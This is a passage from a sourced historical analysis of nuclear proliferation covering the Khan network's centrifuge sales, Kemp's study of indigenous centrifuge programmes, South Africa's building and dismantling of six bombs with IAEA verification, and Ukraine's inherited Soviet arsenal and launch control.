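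Pakistan could not make everything the plant needed, so Khan used his contacts in Europe to buy the rest. His organisation also bought dual-use equipment, which has ordinary industrial uses as well, from suppliers in several countries. Burr concludes that espionage would not have been enough without these purchases. The United States and its allies made only half-hearted attempts to stop or slow the programme because Cold War priorities came first. In 1964 Union Carbide had listed Pakistan among the countries that would need inside knowledge, foreign advisers and imported equipment. Khan brought the inside knowledge from Europe and organised the imports.

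In the 1980s and 1990s, Khan's network sold drawings and old Pakistani parts to other governments. Libya made almost no use of its purchases before it renounced its programme in 2003. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Iran obtained its first drawings and components in 1987 but did not begin testing a complete cascade until April 2006. It suspended the work during negotiations, but only for a few of those 19 years.

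Historians disagree about whether the sales gave Iran a head start. Feroz Hassan Khan, who wrote a history of the Pakistani bomb, thinks they did. Kemp argues that Iran would have done better to develop the simple Soviet type of centrifuge.

North Korea was the network's most capable customer. It chose a better Pakistani design and soon began making the parts itself, probably by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not help it get its first bomb sooner, but they have no doubt enlarged its arsenal since.

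Iraq rejected Khan's offer because it feared a sting operation. It had started its own centrifuge programme in 1987 and made poor progress until several disaffected German engineers joined. With their help, the Iraqis built a modified version of an old Urenco machine and tested it just before the Gulf War in January 1991, less than four years after starting.

Experienced engineers seem to have mattered more than drawings or parts. Libya had drawings and parts but lacked such engineers and made no real progress, whereas Iraq got a machine working with the help of German engineers. These are only a few cases, and the Germans presumably brought design information as well as skill. Drawings could still be valuable to a country with good engineers of its own, as North Korea's progress suggests.

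### Could a country build centrifuges alone?

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had advised the State Department. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that if most countries could build a centrifuge without help, neither the 1960 agreement nor later export controls could have stopped them. He compared the histories of centrifuge programmes, examined what the machine requires, and drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

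Descriptions of Kemp's sample vary slightly. The paper's abstract refers to twenty countries, while Kemp told MIT News that he had studied 21 programmes. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the twenty states built their enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The different criterion may explain the different number.

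On either count, most of the countries managed without much help. Kemp concludes that technology was once a real barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary industry improved while the basic centrifuge of the 1960s stayed the same. He believes that nearly any state could now build a centrifuge without foreign assistance or materials that exporters could control.

His finding is strong evidence against relying on export controls, but weaker evidence about secrecy, because a country that worked from Zippe's report or the published German papers would still count as having had no foreign help. The study cannot show what would have happened if the United States had classified the centrifuge in 1957, when Zippe first arrived in Washington. But it supports what Groth told the Atomic Energy Commission in September 1960, that state secrecy had come a "bit late" and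 might have only "marginal utility" in preventing the spread of the bomb.

It is also less clear that the states that wanted the bomb could have built centrifuges alone. Contrary to Kemp, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea bought from abroad because they could not make the machines at home. The purchases don't prove this, because a government in a hurry may buy what it could have learned to make. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their political and bureaucratic institutions could not run a research programme, and he adds that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. "Nearly any state" in his conclusion must therefore mean any state that can manage a research programme. Hymans found that managing one was the main difficulty for many later bomb projects.

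Montgomery goes further than Kemp and counts the spread of Khan's centrifuges as a success for non-proliferation. He argues that the network led its customers to a difficult design and made them dependent on foreign parts. Because the customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew which orders to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. They followed one cargo from the factory and in 2003 had the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, intercepted. Exposing the network also revealed parts of its customers' programmes, and knowledge of the machines helped in sabotaging Iran's plant, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus.

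Whether the network slowed its customers depends on what they would have done without it. If Kemp is right that they could have built simple centrifuges alone, they may well have lost years by buying from Khan. If they could not, Khan gave them technology they would otherwise have lacked. Montgomery describes Iran and Libya as short of industry and well-run institutions, but these shortages would have hindered a home-made centrifuge too, which partly undercuts his conclusion. Even if the network slowed programmes, it left Iran with an enrichment industry that other governments have been trying to limit ever since.

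The exposure of Khan's customers is better evidence for export controls than for classification. Controls pushed buyers into smuggling, which left a trail that investigators could follow. A country that works from published papers and makes its own parts leaves much less of a trail. Kemp does not want to abolish controls either. As Jenkins explains, controls still force a country to develop its own machines and solve its own problems, which takes time, and make high-performance centrifuges harder to build.

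Classification may have helped keep the best machines out of reach for a while. It did not protect the basic machine, and after about fifteen years Khan's theft had compromised some of the more advanced designs too. Most of the countries in Kemp's study nevertheless stopped before building weapons, including Italy and Sweden, which had developed centrifuges on their own.

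## Why did South Africa build six bombs and then dismantle them?

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It finished its sixth bomb at the end of the 1980s. By then, apartheid, its system of white minority rule, had left it under an arms embargo and cut off from most nuclear trade with the United States. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and less than six months later ordered the weapons destroyed.

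### From mining explosives to a deterrent

The programme began as research into nuclear explosives for mining. The United States was then exploring civilian uses of nuclear explosions, and in 1969 South Africa's Atomic Energy Board formed a committee to study whether they would suit the country's mines. The minister of mines approved secret research in March 1971. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved the development of a nuclear explosive and an underground test site. Stumpf, who headed the board's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, and later supervised the dismantling, describes the first investigation as very modest and confined to studying the literature (Stumpf 1995).

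Accounts differ on when South Africa's nuclear work became a weapons programme. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) lists four dates: 1973 according to American intelligence, 1974 according to de Klerk and the IAEA, 1977 according to Stumpf, and October 1978 according to officials of Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs. The latest dates come from people who ran the programme, and these dates make it look most like a response to outside threats. Hymans's count of five years fits either 1974 to 1979 or 1977 to 1982. The first deliverable weapon was ready in 1982, eleven years after the 1971 approval.

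By the late 1970s the government could point to a threat. Portugal had withdrawn from its colonies of Angola and Mozambique, and from 1975 Cuba sent troops to Angola, eventually 50,000, to support a government allied with the Soviet Union. South Africa was finding it harder to buy conventional arms and expected no outside help if attacked. Stumpf thinks the case for a nuclear deterrent probably convinced the government. But in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, which draws on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers, Liberman (2001) considers the threat remote and nuclear deterrence of limited use against it.

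### How a small programme made the bomb

South Africa mined uranium and wanted to earn more from it by enriching it. Its scientists developed their own process, in which the uranium gas swirls inside a fixed tube instead of a spinning cylinder. It worked well in the laboratory in 1969, and in July 1970 Vorster announced it to parliament, stressing its peaceful uses. The pilot plant near Pretoria was in full operation by March 1977 and produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. In August 1979 a chemical reaction in the gas stopped the plant, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981.

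South Africa had a weapon design before it had enough uranium for a bomb. A small team began work in 1972 at a propulsion laboratory in Cape Province, because the Atomic Energy Board's own site lacked the facilities. The team chose the "gun-type" design, the simpler of the two that the United States used in 1945. They tested a scale model in 1974 and a full-scale one in 1976, both without highly enriched uranium, and by mid-1977 had a device that was complete except for its core. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the plant did not make enough material for that core until the second half of 1979. In the earlier formula, the time needed to make the material (*M*) was therefore longer than the time needed to design the weapon (*D*). Stolen American blueprints might have saved South Africa some money, but it would not have had its first bomb sooner.

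Stumpf puts the cost of the programme at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. That is roughly one per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project in 1996 prices. The dollar figure somewhat understates South Africa's spending, because the rand was worth far more in dollars when the government spent most of the money. Iraq spent far more than South Africa without ever building a bomb. About 1,000 people worked on the South African weapons over the life of the programme, and about 400 at its height, according to Barletta and Ellington.

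Stumpf concludes that a reasonably advanced industrial country can enrich uranium and build a simple weapon, especially if its technical aims are modest. South Africa's enrichment process did not have to be efficient. A larger plant, built to fuel the country's power station, closed in March 1995 because its production costs were too high for the world market. British experts had warned in 1960 that an inefficient plant could still make bomb material, and South Africa later did so with a different technology.

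### What other countries contributed

The best-documented foreign help was civilian. In 1957 South Africa used the Atoms for Peace programme to obtain a research reactor and fuel from the United States, according to Grey Dynamics' *The Forgotten Rogue Nuclear Power of Africa*. The reactor, SAFARI-1, started up in 1965 under IAEA safeguards. Some of South Africa's laboratory heads trained at Argonne in the United States. In 1974 a French company contracted to supply the reactors for a power station at Koeberg, near Cape Town.

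Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the South African programme for the IAEA, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that inspectors never found any weapons activity at these safeguarded sites. Civilian cooperation probably helped South Africa build the bomb mainly by training people, though nobody has shown how much time that saved.

Foreign help with the weapons themselves is much harder to establish. De Klerk told parliament in 1993 that South Africa had obtained no weapons technology or materials from another country. The IAEA could not check this because South Africa had put its military delivery systems and foreign suppliers off limits in advance. According to Kelley, the restriction covered equipment, documents, computer codes, materials and foreign experts, because disclosure could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. That reason suggests there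 were suppliers to protect, although much of what they sold may have been ordinary industrial equipment.

Most of the argument concerns Israel. Israel and South Africa worked together on a ballistic missile, according to NTI, an American nuclear policy organisation. *Israel and the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2004) discusses a 1975 South African military document that recommended acquiring nuclear-armed Jericho missiles, an Israeli type. The document supports earlier interviews in which people said that Israel had offered to sell the missiles. Liberman thinks it also makes their claim that Israel offered warheads more credible. But South Africa's interest in buying the weapons does not prove that Israel offered them, and South Africa eventually built bombs of a simple design that its own engineers had been testing since 1974.

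The IAEA also learned that in 1977 South Africa had received some tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase the power of a nuclear weapon. The IAEA report does not name the supplier. The inspectors were content to record South Africa's explanation that the tritium stayed in storage until 1987 and was then used in commercial light sources.

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash near the southern tip of Africa, consistent with a small nuclear explosion. A panel of scientists appointed by President Carter concluded that it was probably something else, but the CIA and the Los Alamos laboratory, among others, disagreed. Stumpf denies any South African involvement. He points out that no South African device contained highly enriched uranium until that November, and that South African stations measured no fallout. The IAEA's chronology also dates the first complete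 device to November. This evidence makes a test of a South African bomb unlikely, but it has little bearing on rumours that Israel tested its own bomb.

### What the fuel cut-off changed

American classification seems to have made little difference to South Africa, which had its own enrichment process and was not delayed by weapon design. The United States had more influence as a supplier of fuel. In 1976 it stopped exporting fuel for SAFARI-1 and kept South Africa's advance payment, which it did not agree to return until 1981. A 1978 law then barred nuclear exports to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even under existing contracts. South Africa's electricity utility owned uranium that the United States had enriched for Koeberg, but could not get permission to ship it to France to be made into fuel. The US Department of Energy still demanded payment for the enrichment, and the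 utility eventually sold the uranium at a substantial loss.

The diplomatic treatment was similar. In 1977 South Africa lost its seat on the IAEA's board to Egypt. In 1979 the agency's members excluded it from their conference in India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and was also outside the treaty.

Stumpf argues that this kind of isolation can push a government towards the bomb, and that the fuel cut-off probably did so in South Africa. He also argues that the cut-off took away what little leverage Washington had. The second argument is more convincing. The cut-off cannot have started the programme, because Vorster had approved the explosive and the test site two years earlier.

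In August 1977, diplomatic pressure could still stop a South African nuclear test. Soviet satellites had found the test site in the Kalahari desert, where South Africa was about to test its device without a highly enriched core. The Soviet Union told the United States, and after intense diplomatic pressure South Africa covered the shafts with concrete and left the site. South Africa was still counting on American-enriched fuel for Koeberg at the time. Once the United States had withheld that fuel as well, it had less to threaten South Africa with.

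The cut-off also meant that the enrichment plant had to supply fuel for SAFARI-1 and later for test assemblies for Koeberg. This civilian work gave the government a genuine reason to keep enriching uranium, but it also used some capacity that could have gone into weapons.

### A strategy of staged disclosure

In April 1978 the government adopted a three-phase nuclear strategy. In the first phase, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a nuclear capability. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would move to the second phase and consider privately telling the United States or other powers about the capability. If they did not intervene, it would move to the third phase and consider a public announcement or an underground test. South Africa never went beyond the first phase.

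The bomb was therefore supposed to influence Washington as much as Moscow or Havana. The planners hoped Western governments would step in to protect South Africa once they realised it might otherwise use nuclear weapons. Nothing in South Africa's experience suggested that these governments would do so. When the Americans learned of the Kalahari test site, they had joined the Soviet Union in demanding that South Africa abandon it.

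The strategy does explain some features of the programme. The first bomb, finished in 1979, was only for demonstration, and South Africa never converted it into a weapon an aircraft could carry. In the late 1980s Armscor went back to the Kalahari and built a shed over one of the shafts so it could check whether a test was still possible.

It is harder to see why a demonstration would need a ballistic missile or seven weapons, the number a government committee settled on in 1979. Stumpf insists that the government never intended to use the bombs offensively, because it knew that retaliation would be massive. However, an Armscor working group reportedly refined the third phase in 1983 to end with a threat to use the weapons on the battlefield in self-defence. Many members of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid, believed that the government would have dropped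 the bombs on black Africans. Roger Jardine, who coordinated the ANC's science policy, shared this belief.

Liberman regards the confusion over doctrine as evidence against a purely military explanation of the programme. He also considers whether the nuclear establishment promoted the bomb for its own reasons, and finds that secrecy increased the establishment's influence. Secrecy limits the number of people who can question what the weapons are for.

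The weapons also came late. After the demonstration device, Armscor finished a prototype in 1982 and the other four bombs only between 1987 and 1989. The IAEA attributes most of the delay to a strict engineering programme meant to keep the bombs safe and secure in storage, in transport and in accidents. South Africa had no more than two nuclear devices until August 1987, late in the war in Angola.

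### Why did the government give them up?

The threat that had justified the bombs was receding by 1989. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed a settlement under which Cuban troops would leave Angola and South Africa would grant independence to Namibia, which it had ruled for decades. The Soviet Union was also losing interest in African wars. According to Stumpf, the bombs had become unnecessary and might even become a liability.

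NTI gives much the same explanation but also cites the break-up of the Soviet Union, which happened in 1991, two years after de Klerk approved dismantlement in principle. Namibia's independence, in March 1990, also came after his decision. When he made it, the Namibian settlement was still being carried out and could have failed. Liberman still finds the timing of the main decisions consistent with a security motive. But a smaller threat explains only why the government could do without its bombs, not why it dismantled them instead of keeping them in storage.

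De Klerk wanted to destroy the bombs to end South Africa's isolation. Barletta and Ellington record that in September 1989 he told his senior advisers that both apartheid and the nuclear weapons would have to go if the country was to rejoin the international community. During the 1980s South African officials had discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States, and later with Britain and the Soviet Union, but thought that joining would gain them nothing while apartheid lasted. Political reform made membership worthwhile, but South Africa could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

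Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, presents two competing explanations, a realist one in which South Africa disarmed because it faced less of a threat, and an idealist one in which it was sending a signal to Western democracies. The two are more compatible than this suggests, because the settlement in Angola made the bombs less valuable at about the time that reform gave South Africa more to lose by keeping them.

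De Klerk ordered a study of dismantlement shortly after taking office and had approved dismantlement by November. Liberman finds that politicians, rather than the nuclear bureaucracy, made the decisive choices both to arm and to disarm. But some of the groundwork predated de Klerk's presidency. In September 1985, President P. W. Botha confirmed the limit of seven weapons and stopped work on plutonium, which Stumpf sees in retrospect as possibly the first sign of a turnaround. Robin Möser's *Disarming Apartheid* (2024), which draws on new archives and interviews, follows the small group who decided whether to sign the treaty, and their dealings with the Reagan administration and the IAEA from 1981 to 1988.

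The programme was still active when de Klerk stopped it. Armscor was completing a new laboratory for more advanced weapons and planned to replace all seven bombs with upgraded ones by 2000. Botha might well have let this continue. De Klerk's argument to his advisers was about isolation, and there is no good evidence that he acted from a moral objection to nuclear weapons.

The government may have found it easier to disarm because the programme had been disappointing and had produced only a few bombs with no clear use. According to SIPRI's summary of an earlier technical study by Kelley, engineers, physicists, politicians and soldiers often worked at cross purposes, and their failure to deliver on time helped persuade the government to give up the weapons.

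American pressure is a weaker explanation for the 1989 decision to dismantle the bombs, although it had led South Africa to close its test site in 1977 and later made the country's isolation more damaging. Renfrew Christie, an anti-apartheid scientist whom the government had imprisoned for passing nuclear plans to the ANC, said in 2000 that the United States had warned South Africa in January 1990 to destroy its weapons programme to keep it from the ANC. Even if he is right, the warning came two months after de Klerk had approved the plan to dismantle the weapons.

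White leaders may have feared leaving the bomb to a black majority government even without American prompting. De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC on 2 February 1990, the day after the enrichment plant shut down, and he must have known that such a government might follow. Some American and British officials thought this fear influenced the decision to disarm. According to South African History Online, the surviving South African records do not settle the question, and most of those who took part in the decision later denied having this motive. Their denials are weak evidence, since few of them would have wanted to admit it.

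The government's treatment of the uranium is better evidence against the theory that de Klerk mainly wanted to keep the bomb from the ANC. If he had, he would have had good reason to send the highly enriched uranium abroad or dilute it, because it was the part of the bomb that took longest to make. He kept most of it in the country, and Nelson Mandela's government inherited it in 1994. Fear of an ANC government with the bomb may still have sped up the dismantling, and may help explain why officials destroyed so many documents.

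Liberman concludes that explanations based on security, bureaucratic politics and international pressure each have some support, but that the case cannot decide between them because they predict much the same events. Officials also destroyed the papers on nuclear policy, so historians rely heavily on the memories of people with reputations to protect. The explanation that fits the dates best is that de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and peace in Angola meant South Africa would lose little by giving up the bombs. A lack of technical knowledge is not a factor in any of these explanations.

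### Dismantling in secret

On 26 February 1990, De Klerk gave a committee under Stumpf a written order to dismantle the six bombs and an unfinished seventh. The committee could have taken half of every bomb apart first, which would have disabled the whole arsenal quickly. De Klerk chose to dismantle one complete bomb at a time, so that South Africa kept some deterrent until the last one was gone. Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist who audited the work independently, thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to disarming.

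South Africa dismantled the first bomb in July 1990. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, while some of the weapons uranium was still at Armscor. The last of that uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation during the night of 5 September, and the safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 16 September. In October the government declared its nuclear material to the agency, including a large stock of highly enriched uranium, but did not say what the uranium had been for.

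South Africa had no legal duty to disclose its former weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applied to it only from the day it joined, and by the time safeguards began it had no weapons left to declare. Foreign observers guessed the truth anyway because, as Kelley notes, there were few other reasons to have so much highly enriched uranium. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's first report, in September 1992, mentioned "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium accounts but no sign of a weapons programme. A month later, inspectors found testing gear and metalworking equipment in an abandoned building near the enrichment plant.

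On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the remaining weapons documents, and officials finished on 23 March. South African History Online puts the number of documents destroyed at about 12,000. On 24 March de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. Two IAEA inspectors happened to be in the country, and the next day they visited the main buildings where Armscor had made the weapons.

### How the IAEA checked the story

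After South Africa had destroyed its bombs and most of the paperwork about them, the IAEA had to establish that the country had not kept a bomb or the material for one. But South Africa had kept the operating records of its enrichment plant. That plant had produced all of the country's highly enriched uranium, which every bomb needed, so the inspectors could work out how much it had made and compare that with what South Africa had declared.

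One method was to balance the uranium-235 that entered the plant against what came out:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses.

If the product, waste and losses added up to less than the feed, some enriched uranium might be missing. But Stumpf explains that the waste, more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did, and that nobody had measured it accurately because it was worth so little. If the cylinders contained ten times as much uranium-235 as the bombs, a five per cent error in measuring them would equal half the bomb material.

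The inspectors therefore also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. They examined thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant was shut down, and took copies of several thousand, along with some originals as specimens. Technical reports written during the plant's lifetime helped them account for the gas it had lost in unusual chemical reactions. To hide a bomb's worth of uranium, the government would have had to falsify many of these records consistently, over more than a decade.

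By September 1993 the inspectors had greatly reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the plant could have produced. But the records had margins of error, and a separate discrepancy at the larger plant, which made only low-enriched fuel, remained unresolved. According to Kelley, the agency completed its check of the original declaration by 1995.

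The inspectors also had to check the dismantling. They compared Armscor's records of the uranium it had received with the Atomic Energy Corporation's records of what Armscor had sent back, and found that all the highly enriched uranium had been returned. They matched the identification numbers on surviving parts with logbooks that recorded how Armscor had built each weapon. But nobody had recorded how workers took apart the demonstration device, or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the experiments. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari test shafts with sand and concrete.

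Few people at the IAEA knew enough about weapons to judge the rest. Kelley was the only vetted weapons engineer it employed, and his investigation took about 30 working days in the field. Such knowledge was a proliferation risk, since most IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons. The team therefore told South Africa to destroy any remaining parts and drawings that could reveal the design, and to keep the archive records for three months before destroying them too. Kelley now says one lesson of disarmament is that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been thoroughly analyzed. Preserving evidence conflicts with preventing proliferation, because the papers that best prove what a state built may also help another state build it.

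The agency did not preserve its own evidence much better. Kelley writes that in the late 1990s it lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and that it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. The agency monitored old weapons sites and equipment until 2004. In 2010 it formally concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in South Africa was accounted for and in peaceful use.

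### The uranium that stayed

South Africa melted down the bombs' cores but kept the uranium. *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione 2004) put the stock at about 385 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. South Africa has declared the exact figure to the IAEA but has not published it, so outsiders can only estimate it roughly. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* gives a range of 100 to 1,000 kilograms. The country has used the material to make medical isotopes, under inspection. South Africa had rebuffed repeated American demands to give it up, according to a 2015 Center for Public Integrity investigation cited by NTI.

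Most of the cost of a bomb lies in this material, so South Africa has kept a valuable part of its old capability. Other governments tolerated this because they trusted South Africa. They did not trust Libya, and Kelley recalls that the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas from that country. South Africa has since closed its enrichment plants and accepted the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. Cirincione still had doubts in 2004, citing reports that some former South African weapons scientists were working in the Middle East and that the country's Atomic Energy Corporation had secretly sold equipment to China.

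### Secrecy and credibility

South Africa first kept its bombs secret, and later kept secret that it had dismantled them. It had announced its enrichment plant in 1970, so it had to conceal only what the plant was for. The secrecy worked fairly well. Satellites exposed the test site, and Western governments had strong suspicions, but they did not know how many weapons South Africa had or when it started to dismantle them.

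After 1991 the same secrecy made it hard for the government to show that it really had disarmed. Inspectors saw weapons-grade uranium, accounts that did not balance and a building full of unexplained equipment, and a state that was cheating would have looked much the same to them. After the announcement of March 1993, they could test the government's story by interviewing the people who had built the bombs, entering the vaults where Armscor had kept them, and comparing the logbooks with the uranium accounts. South Africa gave them a standing invitation to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", and Kelley reports that it granted every request to visit other industrial and scientific organisations.

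Stumpf complained that during the investigation the outside world put unnecessary pressure on South Africa, which he thought might have derailed the process in other circumstances. He still recommended full openness for any state that wants to convince others it has disarmed. South Africa's experience supports his advice. Historians no longer argue much about whether it destroyed its six bombs, but they still argue about what it got from Israel, a subject it kept closed.

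## Why did Ukraine give up the Soviet weapons on its territory, and could it have used them?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. It had not needed to produce fissile material or design a bomb, the work that delayed most other states. But Moscow kept the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant that could replace the warheads as they aged. By 1996 Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, help with dismantling, and written promises that Russia later broke.

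### What the Soviet Union left behind

*Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), a study based on Ukrainian and American archives and interviews, gives the most detailed count. Mariana Budjeryn, a researcher at Harvard, later wrote *Inheriting the Bomb*, a full history of Ukraine's disarmament.

| Type of weapon | Delivery systems in Ukraine | Nuclear warheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SS-19 intercontinental missiles | 130 | 780 |
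| SS-24 intercontinental missiles | 46 | 460 |
| Long-range bombers | 44 | Up to 1,068, on cruise missiles |
| Tactical weapons | Short-range missiles, torpedoes, mines and others | 2,883 |

These figures give about 2,300 strategic (long-range) warheads. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the disarmament talks, counts about 1,900 in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on Budjeryn's book in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*. The difference probably comes from how the cruise missiles were counted, since Sinovets and Budjeryn elsewhere mention only about 500 of the main type.

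Counts of the tactical weapons differ more. Ukraine's president gave the figure of 2,883 in a 2009 statement. Yuriy Kostenko, who led the Ukrainian parliament's working group on the weapons, puts the number between 3,500 and 4,200 in an interview with The Ukrainian Week (*Yuriy Kostenko*, 2024). He says that only the Soviet General Staff knew the exact numbers, and that his group sometimes had to rely on Western sources because they were better than those of Ukraine's defence ministry.

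Soviet secrecy had thus hidden the arsenal from the people who inherited it. In another interview, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo, 2022), Budjeryn explains that the leaders of the Soviet republics did not fully know what was on their territory. When President Leonid Kravchuk and his foreign minister first met James Baker, the US secretary of state, they could only write down his questions about the weapons to take home to their scientists and officers.

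### Who could launch the missiles, and who could stop a launch?

On 25 December 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president and handed his nuclear briefcase to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia (Budjeryn and Sinovets 2018, *Denuclearization Again?*). The briefcase was the only means of authorising a launch, and it needed a key and a code that only Yeltsin now had. The former republics had agreed that the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would decide together, over a special telephone line, whether to use the weapons. But Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree letting him act alone in an emergency. Ukraine's president, Kravchuk, had the telephone but no briefcase, so operational control of the missiles stayed in Moscow.

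Kravchuk seems to have worried more about Russia launching the missiles without him than about being unable to launch them himself. He asked at a press conference why Ukrainians should suffer retaliation for a decision made elsewhere. He wanted a "blocking button" that could physically stop a launch from Ukraine. In April 1992 the director of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, told him that nobody could build one into the command system without Russia's agreement.

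Kravchuk settled for a spoken code that he shared with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, the commander of the missile army in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk had agreed not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. This gave Kravchuk a veto only as long as Mikhtyuk stayed loyal to him, and no crisis ever tested the arrangement. Pifer recalls that Ukrainian officials seemed confident that no missile would leave Ukraine without their president's order. Budjeryn replies in the forum that the officials were probably describing this same arrangement.

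Ukraine had more control over warheads in storage. Pifer remembered Ukrainian officials telling him in 1993 that their own personnel ran the three central stores, and retired Russian officers later told him the same. The Russians said they had trusted their Ukrainian counterparts because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow ran the stores, but she now accepts the correction, citing the memoirs of a missile commander in Ukraine who writes that they came under Ukrainian command in 1992. Accounts still differ on when the missile officers swore loyalty to Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told Pifer that the officers had done so in 1992, while Budjeryn wrote that senior commanders waited until February 1994.

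The bombers' weapons had weaker safeguards than the missiles. The Soviet military normally stored them about a mile from the runway, so control depended largely on the guards. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, thought the electronic locks on the bombers' cruise missiles would only have delayed unauthorized use.

Kostenko claims Ukraine could have used the tactical weapons too, because Moscow did not control their launch. But Budjeryn wrote that all the tactical weapons had coded locks. Polina Sinovets points out in the forum that, according to the Russian general responsible for nuclear weapons, even Russia's own forces did not have all their locks until 1993. Russia's haste to remove the tactical weapons suggests it was not sure they were secure. They were all in Russia by May 1992, before Ukraine had finished building its own army.

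### Could Ukraine have taken control?

Keeping the launch codes from Ukraine was a form of custody and had little to do with keeping weapons science secret. Physics cannot reveal an arbitrarily chosen code, but a code protects only the weapons it is fitted to. A state with the weapons and good enough engineers can try to replace the control system instead of finding the code.

Ukraine had engineers with the relevant expertise. Sinovets writes that its factories had made 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles, and the Pivdenmash plant had built the SS-24s. A company in Kharkiv had made the devices that blocked unauthorised launches. Two American analyses from 1993, which Sinovets and Budjeryn cite, estimated that Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to gain operational control of the weapons. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, an opinion article,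 cites newly found documents to dispute the view that Ukraine lacked the technical ability to operate them. Budjeryn largely agrees, but she reaches a different conclusion about whether Ukraine should have tried.

Control of the missiles would have helped Ukraine less than it might seem, because Soviet planners had chosen them to reach the United States. The SS-24s had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, so they could not hit targets in European Russia. Budjeryn told Giacomo that Ukraine's missiles could threaten only places as distant as Vladivostok. This seems too strong for the older SS-19s, which, according to her own study with Sinovets, the Soviet Union had tested at about 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Moscow. But the SS-19s would reach the end of their service life in 1998, and their liquid fuel was toxic and corrosive. The cruise missiles would have suited Ukraine better,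 but Shaw notes in *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a review of Budjeryn's book, that nobody in Ukraine lobbied to keep them.

The larger problem was keeping an arsenal working after the inherited warheads expired. Ukraine mined uranium and had 15 power reactors, but it had no enrichment plant, reprocessing plant or warhead factory. It also lacked a missile test site and the satellites needed for targeting and early warning.

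In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency studied what it would take to build a guidance system for the SS-24s, a centrifuge enrichment plant and a warhead factory. It judged all three feasible, at a cost of about $3 billion. That was nearly a third of the annual state budget, which Kostenko puts at around $10 billion at the time. The foreign ministry expected the warheads to last another 5 to 10 years, after which reprocessing their fissile material would cost $400 million to $500 million a year. Inflation in 1993 exceeded 10,000 per cent, according to Bivings (2023) in *Why Ukraine doesn't have nuclear weapons*.

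Secrecy about weapons science would have been a minor obstacle by comparison. Budjeryn says Ukraine had the know-how to build the missing plants but not the money. According to unconfirmed reports, one of its missile design bureaus received Soviet warhead designs in late 1991. Sinovets and Budjeryn think Ukraine was better prepared for a nuclear programme than India, Pakistan or North Korea had been, and all three of those countries built nuclear weapons.

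It is unclear whether Ukraine ever tried to take control of the weapons. In 1993 the CIA and the Russian military allegedly detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system, but Russia may have spread such reports to alarm Washington. Ukraine's chief of general staff later said nobody had asked his officers to plan for taking control.

### From the sovereignty declaration to a claim of ownership

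Ukraine renounced nuclear weapons in July 1990, while it was still a Soviet republic. Its parliament declared that Ukraine intended to become neutral and would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and against Moscow for covering up the accident. Volodymyr Vasylenko, the diplomat who wrote the clause, also thought that Ukraine could not be fully independent while Moscow controlled weapons on its soil.

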